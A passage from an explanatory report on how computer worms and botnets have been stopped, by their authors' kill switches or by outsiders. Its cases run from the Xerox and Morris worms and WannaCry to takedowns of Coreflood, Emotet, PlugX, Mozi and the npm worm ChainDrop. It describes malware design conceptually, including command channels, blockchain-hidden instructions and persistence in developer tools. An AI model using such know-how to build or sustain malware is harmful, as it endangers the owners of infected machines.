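3. Armis recorded 2.56 attacks an hour, apparently per decoy. Multiplying 2.56 by 56,000 gives about 143,000 infected machines, and Armis's own total was around 145,000.

The decoys fill the gap in the sinkhole data because only copies that keep running attack them. They miss machines whose firewalls keep the scanning inside a company, and machines that have finished their 24 hours of scanning and not restarted. A 2017 estimate from similar decoys was 240,000 machines. So the number of machines with a running copy may have fallen by only about 40% in two years, though by 2019 most of those copies were probably edited ones with the broken payload.

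Antivirus companies still block the worm, but their counts depend on how many customers they have. Sophos recorded 4.3 million attempts in August 2019, almost as many as in the whole last quarter of 2018, and Mackenzie warned that the increase could reflect changes in the customer base. The newest figures are in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026). Roughly 5,100 (7.14%) of the 71,860 users whom the company protected from ransomware between April and June 2026 had encountered WannaCry, which made it the most common ransomware family Kaspersky identified by name. The share was 5.87% a quarter earlier, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026), but WannaCry's share can rise simply because other ransomware declines.

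Those 5,100 people were not infected, and the figure doesn't separate the original worm from edited copies. But it means that nine years of patching have not removed WannaCry. To last that long, each running copy must on average produce about one new copy, or copies must survive on machines that nobody cleans.

### How many infections the stop averted

Any estimate of infections averted depends on how far the worm would have spread if nobody had registered the domain. Kryptos Logic wrote in May 2017 that the payload had hit a few hundred thousand machines before the registration, and that the worm had since reached another 2 to 3 million without harming them. It added that without the kill switch the worm could plausibly have infected tens of millions. Three weeks later, Neino told Congress that 1 to 2 million machines might have been affected before the registration and that the domain had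 since protected at least 10 to 15 million.

The same company's figures for the same few hours therefore differ severalfold. Neino's is based on the speed of the attack that the sinkhole recorded after the domain was registered, and assumes that the worm had spread at a similar speed in the morning. The figure for machines spared comes from dividing 60 million attempts by four to six attempts per machine, a ratio that is uncertain for the same reasons that hits are a poor count of machines.

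Both estimates of machines spared also assume that every machine on which the program exited would otherwise have lost its files. This is reasonable for a single machine on 12 May but less so in later weeks. Without the kill switch, owners would have seen ransom notes, disconnected their machines and patched them. Because the kill switch prevented visible damage, thousands of organisations left their machines vulnerable, as Kryptos Logic pointed out. Many of the machines that sent hits in June would not have been open to infection if the worm had been encrypting files since May. A machine can also send hits every month but lose its files only once, so the number of machines spared is smaller than the 900 million hits.

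The sinkhole's log also undercounts the infections prevented. A copy that exits infects nobody, so the machines it would have infected never appear in the log. This is why the estimate of tens of millions is so much higher than the number of machines observed. It assumes that the worm would have kept spreading through the remaining vulnerable machines before their owners could react. In December 2017, Kryptos Logic put the cost of such an outbreak at tens of billions of dollars, compared with billions for the first few hours. That estimate was based partly on losses that companies had reported after NotPetya, a destructive worm that struck in June 2017, so it assumes WannaCry's victims would have suffered comparable damage.

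The English health service is a smaller case with better records. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, covers 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The worm locked 34 of them out of devices, and another 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found 21 more trusts that had not been locked out but whose systems had tried to contact the domain.

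Another 21 trusts contacted the kill-switch domain but were not locked out. If the worm reached all of them after the domain was registered, the kill switch kept the number of locked-out trusts at 34 instead of 55 or more. But some or all of the 21 may have contacted the domain as part of their own security work, and NHS England, which led the response, doesn't know which. The National Audit Office concludes only that the attack could have caused more disruption, and gives no number.

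The regional figures are better evidence. Of the 34 locked-out trusts, 29 were in two regions, the North and the Midlands and East. NHS England believes the worm hit these regions early on 12 May, before the kill switch was active, and doesn't think their security was worse. If that is right, the difference between these regions and the others suggests how much the domain prevented. This assumes that the other regions had as many vulnerable machines and that the worm would have reached them later that day. The comparison also depends on when the stop happened. The National Audit Office puts it in the evening, when the researchers understood what they had done, but the domain had been live since mid-afternoon. Using the evening would count several hours of protection as part of the uncontrolled outbreak.

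The health service would have acted to limit the worm's spread even without the kill switch. The attack came on a Friday, and most family doctors' practices close at weekends. By Sunday evening 44% of them had installed the necessary patches, and staff worked through the weekend to prevent a new wave on Monday. Without the kill switch, the worm could have spread among hospitals all weekend, but far fewer practices would have been vulnerable on Monday than on Friday.

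## Stops that authors kept, and worms that had none

WannaCry's creators could have stopped their worm by registering one domain, but they left it running. Four older programs differed in whether they had a way to be stopped. Two researchers at Xerox had built a stop into their program and used it. The Morris worm and SQL Slammer had no built-in stop. Stuxnet had several partial stops, and an American president reportedly asked whether to shut the worm down.

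### The Xerox worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where more than 100 computers called Altos shared a local network. Most Altos sat idle at night, running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp wrote programs that spread across the idle machines to do useful work, and called them worms after the unkillable "tapeworm" in a 1975 novel by John Brunner. *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) summarised the experiments, so they began no later than 1980. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes them more fully.

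These worms weren't malicious and didn't break into anything. Each one consisted of copies called segments, one per machine, and every segment carried the number of machines that the whole worm should occupy. The segments sent each other regular status reports. When one fell silent, the others presumed it dead and looked for a replacement:

1. A segment asks another machine whether it is idle.
2. If the machine answers yes, the segment asks it to restart over the network and to load its program from the segment.
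3. The machine loads a copy of the worm and joins it.

The two researchers also built every worm without software for writing to disks, so that it could not damage a disk left in an idle Alto.

One night they left a small worm running to test this recruiting procedure. In the morning they found dozens of machines dead. If somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the test ran briefly before the worm took over the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that one copy had become corrupted while moving between machines, so that every new segment crashed as it started. The worm therefore never reached its intended size and kept recruiting. The building was large, nobody could tell which machines were still sending out copies, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

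Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and had prepared for it. They used a separate control program to send a special packet with a command for every running worm to stop, whatever else it was doing, and all worm activity ceased. This is the clearest example of a recall mechanism among the four cases, and they seem to have used it within hours of noticing the problem.

About 100 machines around the building were still down after the stop packet halted the worm. A crashed Alto had no program running and could not use the network, so somebody had to walk to each one and restart it. Leaving the disk software out of the worm had probably limited the damage to crashes.

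The packet worked because one organisation ran the whole network and every copy contained the code that responded to the packet. The researchers were also lucky that the corruption hadn't damaged that code, or they would have been back to hunting through the building. A fault that makes a program run out of control can also break its kill switch, so testing the switch on a healthy copy doesn't show that it will work in an emergency.

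Shoch and Hupp later found other ways for a worm to outgrow its limit. For example, suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a network cable, and somebody disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement on another machine, so there are now two worms of two segments each. When the cable is reconnected, four machines are running segments instead of two. Shoch and Hupp responded by making segments exchange more information and writing a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could automatically shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew too large. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble until their authors stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

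### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The network then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he had to keep it from piling up on machines and slowing them down.

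Robert Morris gave his worm two limits. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy, and if so it normally moved on. Each copy also stopped for good when its machine shut down, which the judges in his case thought typically happened every week or two.

Morris saw that the first limit let other programmers protect their machines by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. If other copies query an infected machine seven times a week, it gains about one extra copy a week, and the next shutdown clears them all. If they query it seven times an hour, it gains about 168 extra copies in a week. Each extra copy also queries other machines, which raises the rate for all of them. Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would query machines, and computers around the country slowed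 to a halt or crashed.

The worm ran out of control because of a rule Morris had added to stop outsiders from blocking it. Without that rule, any administrator who understood the worm could have kept it off a machine by falsely signalling that a copy was already running there. Even if none had done so, the outbreak would have been much milder because copies would not have piled up.

Morris had no way to reach copies already running. The judges describe none, and programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who took the worm apart found only one thing that resembled a command channel. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) says the code contained the address of a computer at Berkeley, and the team suspected that the worm was reporting to it. A colleague then searched hundreds of megabytes of traffic records from a network with infected machines and found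 nothing unusual going to Berkeley.

Morris could still tell people how to fight the worm. Sunder (1988), in *Harvard Had First Chance To Stop Damaging 'Virus'*, reported in the student newspaper that he telephoned two friends at Harvard, Andrew Sudduth and Paul Graham, in the early hours of 3 November. The worm had disabled Morris's own computer at Cornell, so he asked Sudduth to send out a warning with instructions. Sudduth told the paper that he had sent the message only to Harvard, not realising how big the problem was. Eichin and Rochlis, however, trace an anonymous message from a Harvard terminal to an international mailing list of network specialists at 3:34 that morning, and identify Sudduth as the sender. The judges also describe an anonymous message sent from Harvard over the network. The wider message almost certainly existed, despite what Sudduth told the newspaper.

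Sudduth's message did almost no good. The judges found that the network was too clogged to deliver it in time. Eichin and Rochlis write that one relay held it for 20 hours and that it took another six to reach MIT. But the mail headers they print show it arriving at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after he sent it. The MIT team first saw it that afternoon.

The delay mattered because the message contained something that the defenders didn't yet know. One way the worm got in was through a flaw in *fingerd*, a program that answered requests for information about a computer's users, and the message told administrators to repair or switch off that program. Defenders had to find the flaw themselves, and it took them most of Thursday:

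| Time on 3 November (US eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:34 am | Sudduth's message, which covers the *fingerd* flaw, leaves Harvard |
| 5:58 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley publishes the first fix, which closes a hole in the mail software and suggests renaming two programming tools that the worm needs |
| About 8 am | Another Berkeley programmer works out the *fingerd* attack and emails a colleague, who doesn't read the message until the crisis is over |
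| About 6 pm | MIT staff see the worm running on a machine that they had thought immune, and infer that it came in through *fingerd* |
| 10:18 pm | Bostic publishes a corrected version of *fingerd* |

Prompt delivery could have saved the people fighting the worm up to 14 hours on that flaw. An author without a kill switch may still know more about the software than anyone else, and that knowledge can be very useful during the first day of an outbreak.

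Bostic's suggestion about the tools was especially useful because it worked even against ways in that nobody had discovered yet. The worm sent each new machine a short program as source code and had the machine compile it into a program that could run. If an administrator renamed the compiler, the worm couldn't find it. Spafford (1991) adds in *The Internet Worm Incident* that researchers at Purdue University had found another simple method by about 9 pm on Thursday.

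All of these fixes worked one machine at a time, and each administrator had to hear about them first. Staff at MIT's statistics centre spent much of Thursday morning trying to clear the worm from their computers, but infected neighbouring machines reinfected them. Other sites disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but, as Spafford points out, also cut them off from the instructions for removing it. The MIT Media Lab posted a notice that it would exchange no outside mail until somebody found a cure and a way of spreading the news without email.

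The US General Accounting Office reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that most sites were clear of the worm after two days, largely thanks to university experts. The worm apparently did no permanent damage, although a few changes to its code could have made it do a great deal. The appeal judges put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

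Many accounts put the number of infected machines at 6,000, and the GAO repeated it as "reportedly up to 6,000". Eichin and Rochlis trace the figure to MIT officials, who told a television crew that perhaps 10% of the university's 2,000 computers had caught the worm and that the internet had 60,000 computers. Reporters applied the 10% to the 60,000, but the 10% was "a pure guess". A forecasting question about whether a worm would infect more than 5,000 machines would have resolved yes because of that guess.

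### SQL Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, for which a patch had existed since the previous July. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. *MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003), a warning from CERT/CC, the security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the worm sent copies of itself to random addresses and had no other payload.

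It therefore had no kill switch and no way to receive instructions. Nobody has established who wrote it, but several teams took the code apart and found nothing its creator could have used to stop it.

Slammer became famous for how fast it spread. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, but Slammer sent one packet and moved on, so only the speed of the infected machine's internet connection limited it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated from traffic reaching unused addresses that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's initial rate.

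Slammer slowed down after about three minutes, when it was sending 55 million packets a second and had filled up many of the networks it was using. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later journal article by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), concludes that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This is a lower bound, because mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were watching.

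The worm harmed people through its traffic. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University in Chicago, recalls in *Slammer* (2023), published by the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, that a handful of infected machines there made the university's internet connection practically unusable.

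Within an hour, many network operators had blocked traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel through which Slammer entered. The worm was easy to filter because its packets were simple to recognise and few people needed that port for anything important. If it had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues nevertheless found that filtering Slammer "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", because nearly every vulnerable machine was infected before the first filter went up. Filtering did relieve the networks. Kristoff remembers many hours of disruption, which ended as operators installed more filters and took infected machines offline.

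The new infections had ended mostly because Slammer ran out of machines to infect. A graph of infections would have levelled off within minutes, just as it would after a successful stop, while 75,000 copies went on flooding the internet. Moore and colleagues point out that a cleverer worm could have gone quiet at that moment and stayed on those machines for later use. They think just identifying the attack could have taken hours or days if Slammer had been active for only ten minutes.

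Slammer existed only in a machine's working memory, so a restart deleted it, but an unprotected server could catch it again. At 07:50 UTC, a little over two hours into the outbreak, a network operator posted to a mailing list that a server he had restarted was no longer sending out worm traffic (Stewart (2003), in *SQL Server Worm?*). Moore and colleagues estimated that at its full rate the worm could reach 90% of all internet addresses in a little over ten minutes, so an unprotected server that came back online during the peak would probably have caught it again before its owner had finished downloading the patch. The Australian response team AUSCERT passed on a bulletin that advised owners to download the patch before restarting. Microsoft's *A denial of service security issue about the W32.Slammer worm* recommends setting the database to stay off after the restart, installing the patch,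 and then switching the database back on.

Plenty of owners never did this. Slammer's decline took years:

- In 2003 and 2004, a monitoring network run by SANS saw 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day scanning for vulnerable servers, according to Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*.
- In early 2011 Slammer was still one of the most common network attacks that Kaspersky recorded, and it tried to infect at least 200,000 machines a day. On 9 March the number suddenly fell, soon reaching about 15,000. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) considered an earthquake in Japan, new Microsoft patches and filtering by a large internet provider, and found that none of them fitted the data well.
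- In 2016 Ullrich counted about 50 addresses a day, and didn't know whether these were infected machines or researchers running scans.
- In early 2023 Kristoff monitored about 300 systems around the internet for several weeks and did not receive a single copy. Some networks were still blocking port 1434.

Slammer ran only in memory, which probably explains much of this. A copy lasted only until the next restart, so it had to infect another machine before then. As owners patched or replaced old servers and the filters stayed up, the reproduction number would have fallen below 1. WannaCry survives a restart and is still circulating.

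### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Its creators had begun releasing it by June 2009, and a Belarusian security company discovered it a year later. The most detailed study of the code is *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec.

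They found that Stuxnet's creators had put a good deal of work into limiting and controlling it:

- Each copy compared the computer's date with a date in its own settings, and exited if the date was later than 24 June 2012.
- A copy on a USB stick deleted itself from the stick after infecting three computers.
- Infected machines with internet access contacted two command servers, disguised as football websites, which could send back new code to run.
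- Infected machines on the same local network compared versions, and those with an older one fetched the newer one from their neighbours.
- The program included a routine for uninstalling itself.

The expiry date is a kill switch, but the creators chose it before release, so it could not by itself stop the worm any earlier. To stop it sooner, they would have had to send out something new, such as a version with an earlier date or an instruction to run the uninstaller. The update channel should have allowed this on machines that could reach the servers, and the exchange between neighbours would have carried a new version to some machines without internet access. Machines with neither connection would have kept the old version.

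The channel did not last. After Stuxnet became public in the summer of 2010, defenders redirected the addresses of both command servers to keep the attackers from controlling the victims' computers, and Symantec used the incoming connections to count infections. This also took away the creators' main way of calling the worm off, so they were less able to stop it in August than they had been in June.

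By then the worm had spread far beyond its target. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010, roughly 60% in Iran and the rest in more than 150 countries. Few of the machines suffered much harm, because the payload acted only on industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz.

The creators' reaction is known only through journalism. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012, *The New York Times*) relies on unnamed participants. According to this account, aides told President Obama in the summer of 2010 that the worm had got out of Natanz, and blamed a programming error that they suspected the Israelis of introducing. Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" His aides told him that it was unclear how much the Iranians had learned about the code, and that the worm was still doing damage. He decided to continue, and newer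 versions followed.

The worm may have escaped without any programming error. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had infected first. A worm that copies itself across company networks and USB sticks would spread outwards from those organisations even if its code worked as intended.

The meaning of "shut this thing down" is also unclear. Ending the sabotage campaign would have been simple, since the creators only had to stop sending new versions. Recalling 100,000 copies from computers around the world would have been much harder, and Sanger doesn't report that anyone told the president whether it was possible. The episode is good evidence that the creators chose not to stop, but it does little to show that they could have stopped every copy.

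Stuxnet's spread eventually declined because Microsoft patched the Windows flaws it used, antivirus companies learned to remove it, and its expiry date arrived in June 2012. The date check did not delete copies, and because it used each computer's own clock, the worm could have kept running on a machine with the wrong date.

### No recall mechanism is not the same as no stop

Morris and Slammer's unknown author lost the ability to stop their worms the moment they released them. Yet administrators cleared the Morris worm from most sites in two days, and Slammer now seems to be extinct. Reading the code can show that a worm has no recall mechanism, but whether anyone can stop it also depends on how it gets in, whether it survives a restart, and how many owners patch their machines. So a question about whether a worm's creators can recall it will often resolve differently from one about whether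 it is still spreading a month later.

A worm's speed limits what either kind of stop can do. If Slammer's author had kept a perfect kill switch and used it after ten minutes, more than 90% of the vulnerable machines would already have been infected. The switch would still have helped, because most of the harm came from the worm's traffic in the hours that followed. If the worm had wiped disks on arrival, the switch would have been nearly useless.

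## Outsiders who shut malware down

Hutchins only had to register a domain to trigger WannaCry's kill switch, but most outsiders who have shut malware down had to do more. Their methods depended on what the malware needed. Some took over the server that sent it commands, some exploited a bug in its code, and some ran a service it had to pass through to spread. Several of the best-documented cases involve botnets that spread by email or with help from their operators. These aren't strictly worms, but the same methods can work on worms.

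### Taking over the command server

Coreflood recorded what people typed on Windows computers so that criminals could steal from their bank accounts. By 2011 it had been running for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million machines, according to *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. On 12 April 2011 the US government seized Coreflood's five command servers and moved to take the 29 domain names that infected machines used to reach them.

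Seizing the servers would not have been enough, because a copy of Coreflood that got no reply simply went on recording. The government needed a server that answered, so it set up substitutes under a court order:

1. Coreflood starts whenever the computer starts, and asks a command server for instructions.
2. The request reaches the government's substitute server, which checks whether it comes from the United States.
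3. If so, the server replies with Coreflood's own command to stop running.
4. When the computer restarts, Coreflood starts too, and the exchange repeats.

The Coreflood shutdown worked partly because the botnet was old. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets accepted only commands that provably came from their operators, and Coreflood had no such check.

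Eleven days later, the US government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reported the results. Between 13 and 22 April, daily requests from infected machines fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad. The server never sent the stop command to foreign machines, so the comparison is almost a controlled experiment. It suggests that most of the decline had causes other than that command.

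Prosecutors gave two reasons for Coreflood's decline. Its operators had regularly released new versions to stay ahead of antivirus software, and once they lost their servers, antivirus companies could catch up. The FBI had also begun warning victims through their internet providers, and had reached more of them in the United States than abroad. The real decline was probably somewhat smaller both in the United States and abroad, because the last day of the count was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off.

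The stop command was still useful, because it ended the theft while owners cleaned up their computers. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program was no longer running, staff could investigate the damage without first rushing to stop the loss of data. The court then extended the order, as the US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reports. Removing Coreflood was largely left to owners and antivirus software. CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* reports that Microsoft, unusually, issued a second version of its monthly clean-up tool to deal with it.

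The FBI and Microsoft had less success in 2013 against Citadel, another program for stealing banking details. In *On the Reverse Engineering of the Citadel Botnet*, Rahimian, Ziarati and colleagues (2014) report that seizing its command servers disrupted the botnet but did not stop it completely. They also found that when a copy could not reach its server, it could be made to try a list of alternatives stored in its code. A coalition of companies and registries cut off most of the command channel of Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, by taking control of the domains it was programmed to contact, but nobody ever eradicated the worm.

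Police went further with Emotet, which spread through spam email and then installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says that police in several countries gained access to Emotet's servers in January 2021. Infected machines regularly fetched updates from these servers, so the police replaced the update with their own file. This file cut each machine off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

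Emotet itself also stayed on the machines for another three months. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, had made infected machines report to a police server, and said it needed to identify them to seize evidence and help their owners clean up. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the uninstaller ran at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, according to each computer's own clock. It deleted the entries that made Windows start Emotet. The security company Malwarebytes found that it also tried and failed to move the program file. As a result, many machines probably kept an inactive copy.

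The police had found about 1.6 million internet addresses of apparently infected machines, but the BKA counted only a little over 50,000 systems reporting to its server. Most of the gap is probably because the larger figure includes every address seen over nine and a half months, while the smaller is closer to the number of machines still infected in early 2021.

By November 2021 Emotet was back, according to Malpedia, an online reference work on malware. Elastic's *EMOTET dynamic configuration extraction* later described it as one of the most prolific cybercrime operations, despite the takedowns. The machines had been cleaned, but the people who had the code still had it. A forecasting question on whether police had "ended" Emotet could therefore have resolved yes in May 2021 and no in December.

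### Using a flaw in the malware

A year before the police operation, defenders had found another way to stop Emotet. In early February 2020 its developers rewrote its installer. Within about two days James Quinn, a researcher at the security company Binary Defense, found a bug in the new code, which he describes in *EmoCrash* (Quinn, 2020). The installer looked up an entry in the Windows registry and crashed if the entry was too long.

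Quinn wrote a script, EmoCrash, that put an 832-byte entry in the right place. An administrator could run it on a clean machine as a vaccine or on an infected one as a kill switch. The crash also left a record in the machine's event log, so administrators could see which computers Emotet had tried to infect.

Emotet's developers could fix the bug once they learned of it, so Binary Defense had to keep it from the public. From 12 February it distributed the script privately to defenders, with help from the security group Team Cymru, and gave them strict instructions not to post it. The bug remained for 182 days, until an update on 6 August removed the code that contained it. Quinn doesn't say whether the developers had noticed the script.

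The 182 days somewhat overstate how well EmoCrash worked, because Emotet's operators stopped sending spam on about 7 February and resumed on 17 July, so it faced the full campaign for only about three weeks. EmoCrash also became less effective in April, when an update let Emotet install itself before crashing, though the malware still could not contact its operators. Quinn does not say how many machines were protected, and cites only reports from organisations that used the script to find and clean up infections during the months without spam.

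EmoCrash shows the problem with judging control over malware by what is publicly known. In June 2020, defenders around the world had this tool for blocking Emotet, but a forecaster could not have learned about it from the news.

KmsdBot also had a flaw that could crash it, but its own operators triggered the flaw. The botnet broke into computers with weak passwords and used them to mine cryptocurrency and flood websites with traffic. In November 2022, researchers at the internet company Akamai were studying a copy in their laboratory when the real botnet went silent. Cashdollar (2022), in *Accidentally Crashing a Botnet*, traced this to an attack command against bitcoin.com in which the operators had left out the space between the website's name and the port number. KmsdBot did not check its commands for errors, so the malformed command crashed it.

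Cashdollar's post attributes the crash to the botnet's authors in one place and to Akamai in another. In Dark Reading's *Malware Authors Inadvertently Take Down Own Botnet*, Cashdollar says clearly that the operators caused the crash by accident. Akamai had changed its own copy of the malware to take orders from a laboratory computer, and used it to confirm that the missing space caused the crash. Akamai sent nothing to anyone else's machine.

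Nothing on an infected machine would restart KmsdBot after a crash, so the operators had to break into every machine again. According to *The KmsdBot Deconstructed* (Cashdollar and West, 2023), the botnet was quiet for 48 hours before attempts at infection resumed. Someone who checked on the second day could have concluded that KmsdBot was dead, as Akamai more or less did. The operators later crashed it again by sending it the command that lists files on a Unix computer. Its command server was offline until 10 January 2023, and new versions followed, possibly with error checking. A later version that Akamai examined had also begun to attack internet-connected devices.

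### An abandoned worm and a seven-dollar address

PlugX is a family of spying tools that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used since at least 2008. In 2020 the group Mustang Panda modified PlugX to copy itself to any USB stick plugged into an infected computer. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, the aim was to reach networks without an internet connection. Like Stuxnet, the worm also infected computers far from any plausible target.

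Copies of one version of PlugX all contacted the same IP address for instructions. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia noticed that the address was no longer in use and acquired it for $7. They expected a few thousand infected machines to contact it. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses contacted their server each day, and 2.5 million did so over six months.

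PlugX did not check who was running the server, so Sekoia now had the control that Mustang Panda had given up. Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to use it for cleaning:

- PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. One reply from the server triggers it, and the same reply works on every infected computer, but USB sticks stay infected.
- Six replies can deliver a small program that cleans the computer and any infected stick plugged in at that moment. This also rearranges the folders on the stick and deletes the files that PlugX had collected there.

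Neither method reaches offline computers or unplugged USB sticks. If someone later plugs in an infected stick and opens what looks like its contents, PlugX installs itself again. Aimé and Meslay called the worm "nearly unstoppable" for this reason, even though they could delete any copy that contacted them.

Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to send the command. On 18 July 2024 the Paris prosecutor's office launched a clean-up with Europol's help, and within days the clean-up had reached about a hundred victims in six European countries, according to The Hacker News (2024). Sekoia also built a website where each participating country could choose which of its networks to clean.

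Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infected IP addresses, 22 expressed interest in cleaning them, and 10 did so. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 addresses, mostly using the simpler self-delete command. Each address received almost 11 messages on average, possibly because several infected computers shared an address or because computers kept catching the worm from the same USB stick.

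In early 2024, at least 16 times as many addresses had contacted Sekoia on an ordinary day. The company said the low number was unsurprising, because the countries that asked for cleaning were not the worst affected and some included only a few networks.

The FBI worked with the French police to send PlugX's self-delete command to infected machines in the United States. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, this removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but that figure probably overstates the number of infected machines because IP addresses change.

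The FBI's authority to send the command ended on 3 January. If an American plugged in an infected USB stick the next day, the new copy would have contacted the same server, but the FBI could no longer have made it delete itself. Mustang Panda also has other versions of PlugX that don't depend on that server's address, and Malpedia lists an analysis of a new sample from January 2026.

### Mozi and the signed update

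The Mozi botnet had no command server to seize, because infected devices passed instructions to each other. It infected more than 1.5 million home routers, digital cameras and similar devices from 2019 onwards. The Record reports that China arrested Mozi's creators in 2021. The botnet kept running for another two years.

Activity in the Mozi botnet dropped suddenly in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. WeLiveSecurity's *Who killed Mozi?* reports that on 27 September researchers at the security company ESET spotted a message, sent eight times, that told infected devices to download an update. The update shut down and replaced the original Mozi program, turned off services for remote login and blocked several network ports. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reports that only a small fraction of working bots remained.

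Mozi's creators had protected their instructions with a digital signature. The sender signs each instruction with a private key, and each device checks the signature with a matching public key, so nobody without the private key can forge an instruction. Whoever sent the update had the private key. The update's code also closely resembled the original program's source code.

ESET therefore suggests that Mozi's creators sent the kill switch, or that Chinese police made them cooperate. A thief who had stolen the key and the code would also fit the evidence, though that seems less likely. If the creators acted freely, this was a recall, but if the police forced them, outsiders stopped the botnet through its creators. The technical evidence can't show which happened, because the devices would have behaved the same way in each case.

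The evidence also has a small gap, because the server that hosted the update first appeared in ESET's records on 20 September, more than a month after the collapse. ESET found two versions of the update, the later one containing the earlier, so the earlier version may have caused the collapse in August.

The update did not clean the devices. It set itself to run at startup, as Mozi had, so the sender may still have a program on every device that took the update. It also closed ports and disabled login services that some owners may have wanted to use.

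### Package registries

Worms in software registries have a weak point that Mozi lacked, because the registry's owner can intervene. When the npm worm Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm. Removing a package prevents further downloads from the registry, and revoking the stolen credentials the worm uses to publish keeps it from infecting more packages. Together, these steps can halt an outbreak, although every copy already on a programmer's machine keeps running.

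The registry has to notice the worm first, and several worms in 2026 made that difficult. ChainDrop, the August worm, got in through the automated release process of the popular package keyv. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian report on an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, says the attackers published the infected version through trusted publishing, which lets npm accept releases directly from a project's own build service. The infected version therefore arrived as an official release. Trent adds that such releases use short-lived credentials. Revoking one would do little good while the attackers still controlled the build service and could get another.

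Counts of the affected packages differed widely. StepSecurity found 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a package count about three times as high from Aikido, another security company. Both were published on 5 August. A question about whether a worm would infect 1,000 packages could have resolved yes or no, depending on which company's count it used.

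ChainDrop also received its operators' commands through Ethereum, a public blockchain. Thousands of computers worldwide hold copies of the blockchain, so there is no single server for police to seize or domain for a researcher to register. Saias, a researcher at Akamai, had earlier described a cryptocurrency-mining botnet that hid the address of its backup server on the Bitcoin blockchain, and thought this was likely a defence against takedowns.

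An outsider could still stop ChainDrop from spreading without touching the blockchain, which carries commands only to machines that already have the worm. To infect more packages, the worm has to publish them through npm, and npm can refuse them. Removing the existing copies is harder, because ChainDrop also writes itself into the settings of programming tools such as VS Code and Claude Code, and deleting the infected package doesn't undo that. Owners can still clean their own machines, and company networks can block the services that the worm uses to read the blockchain.

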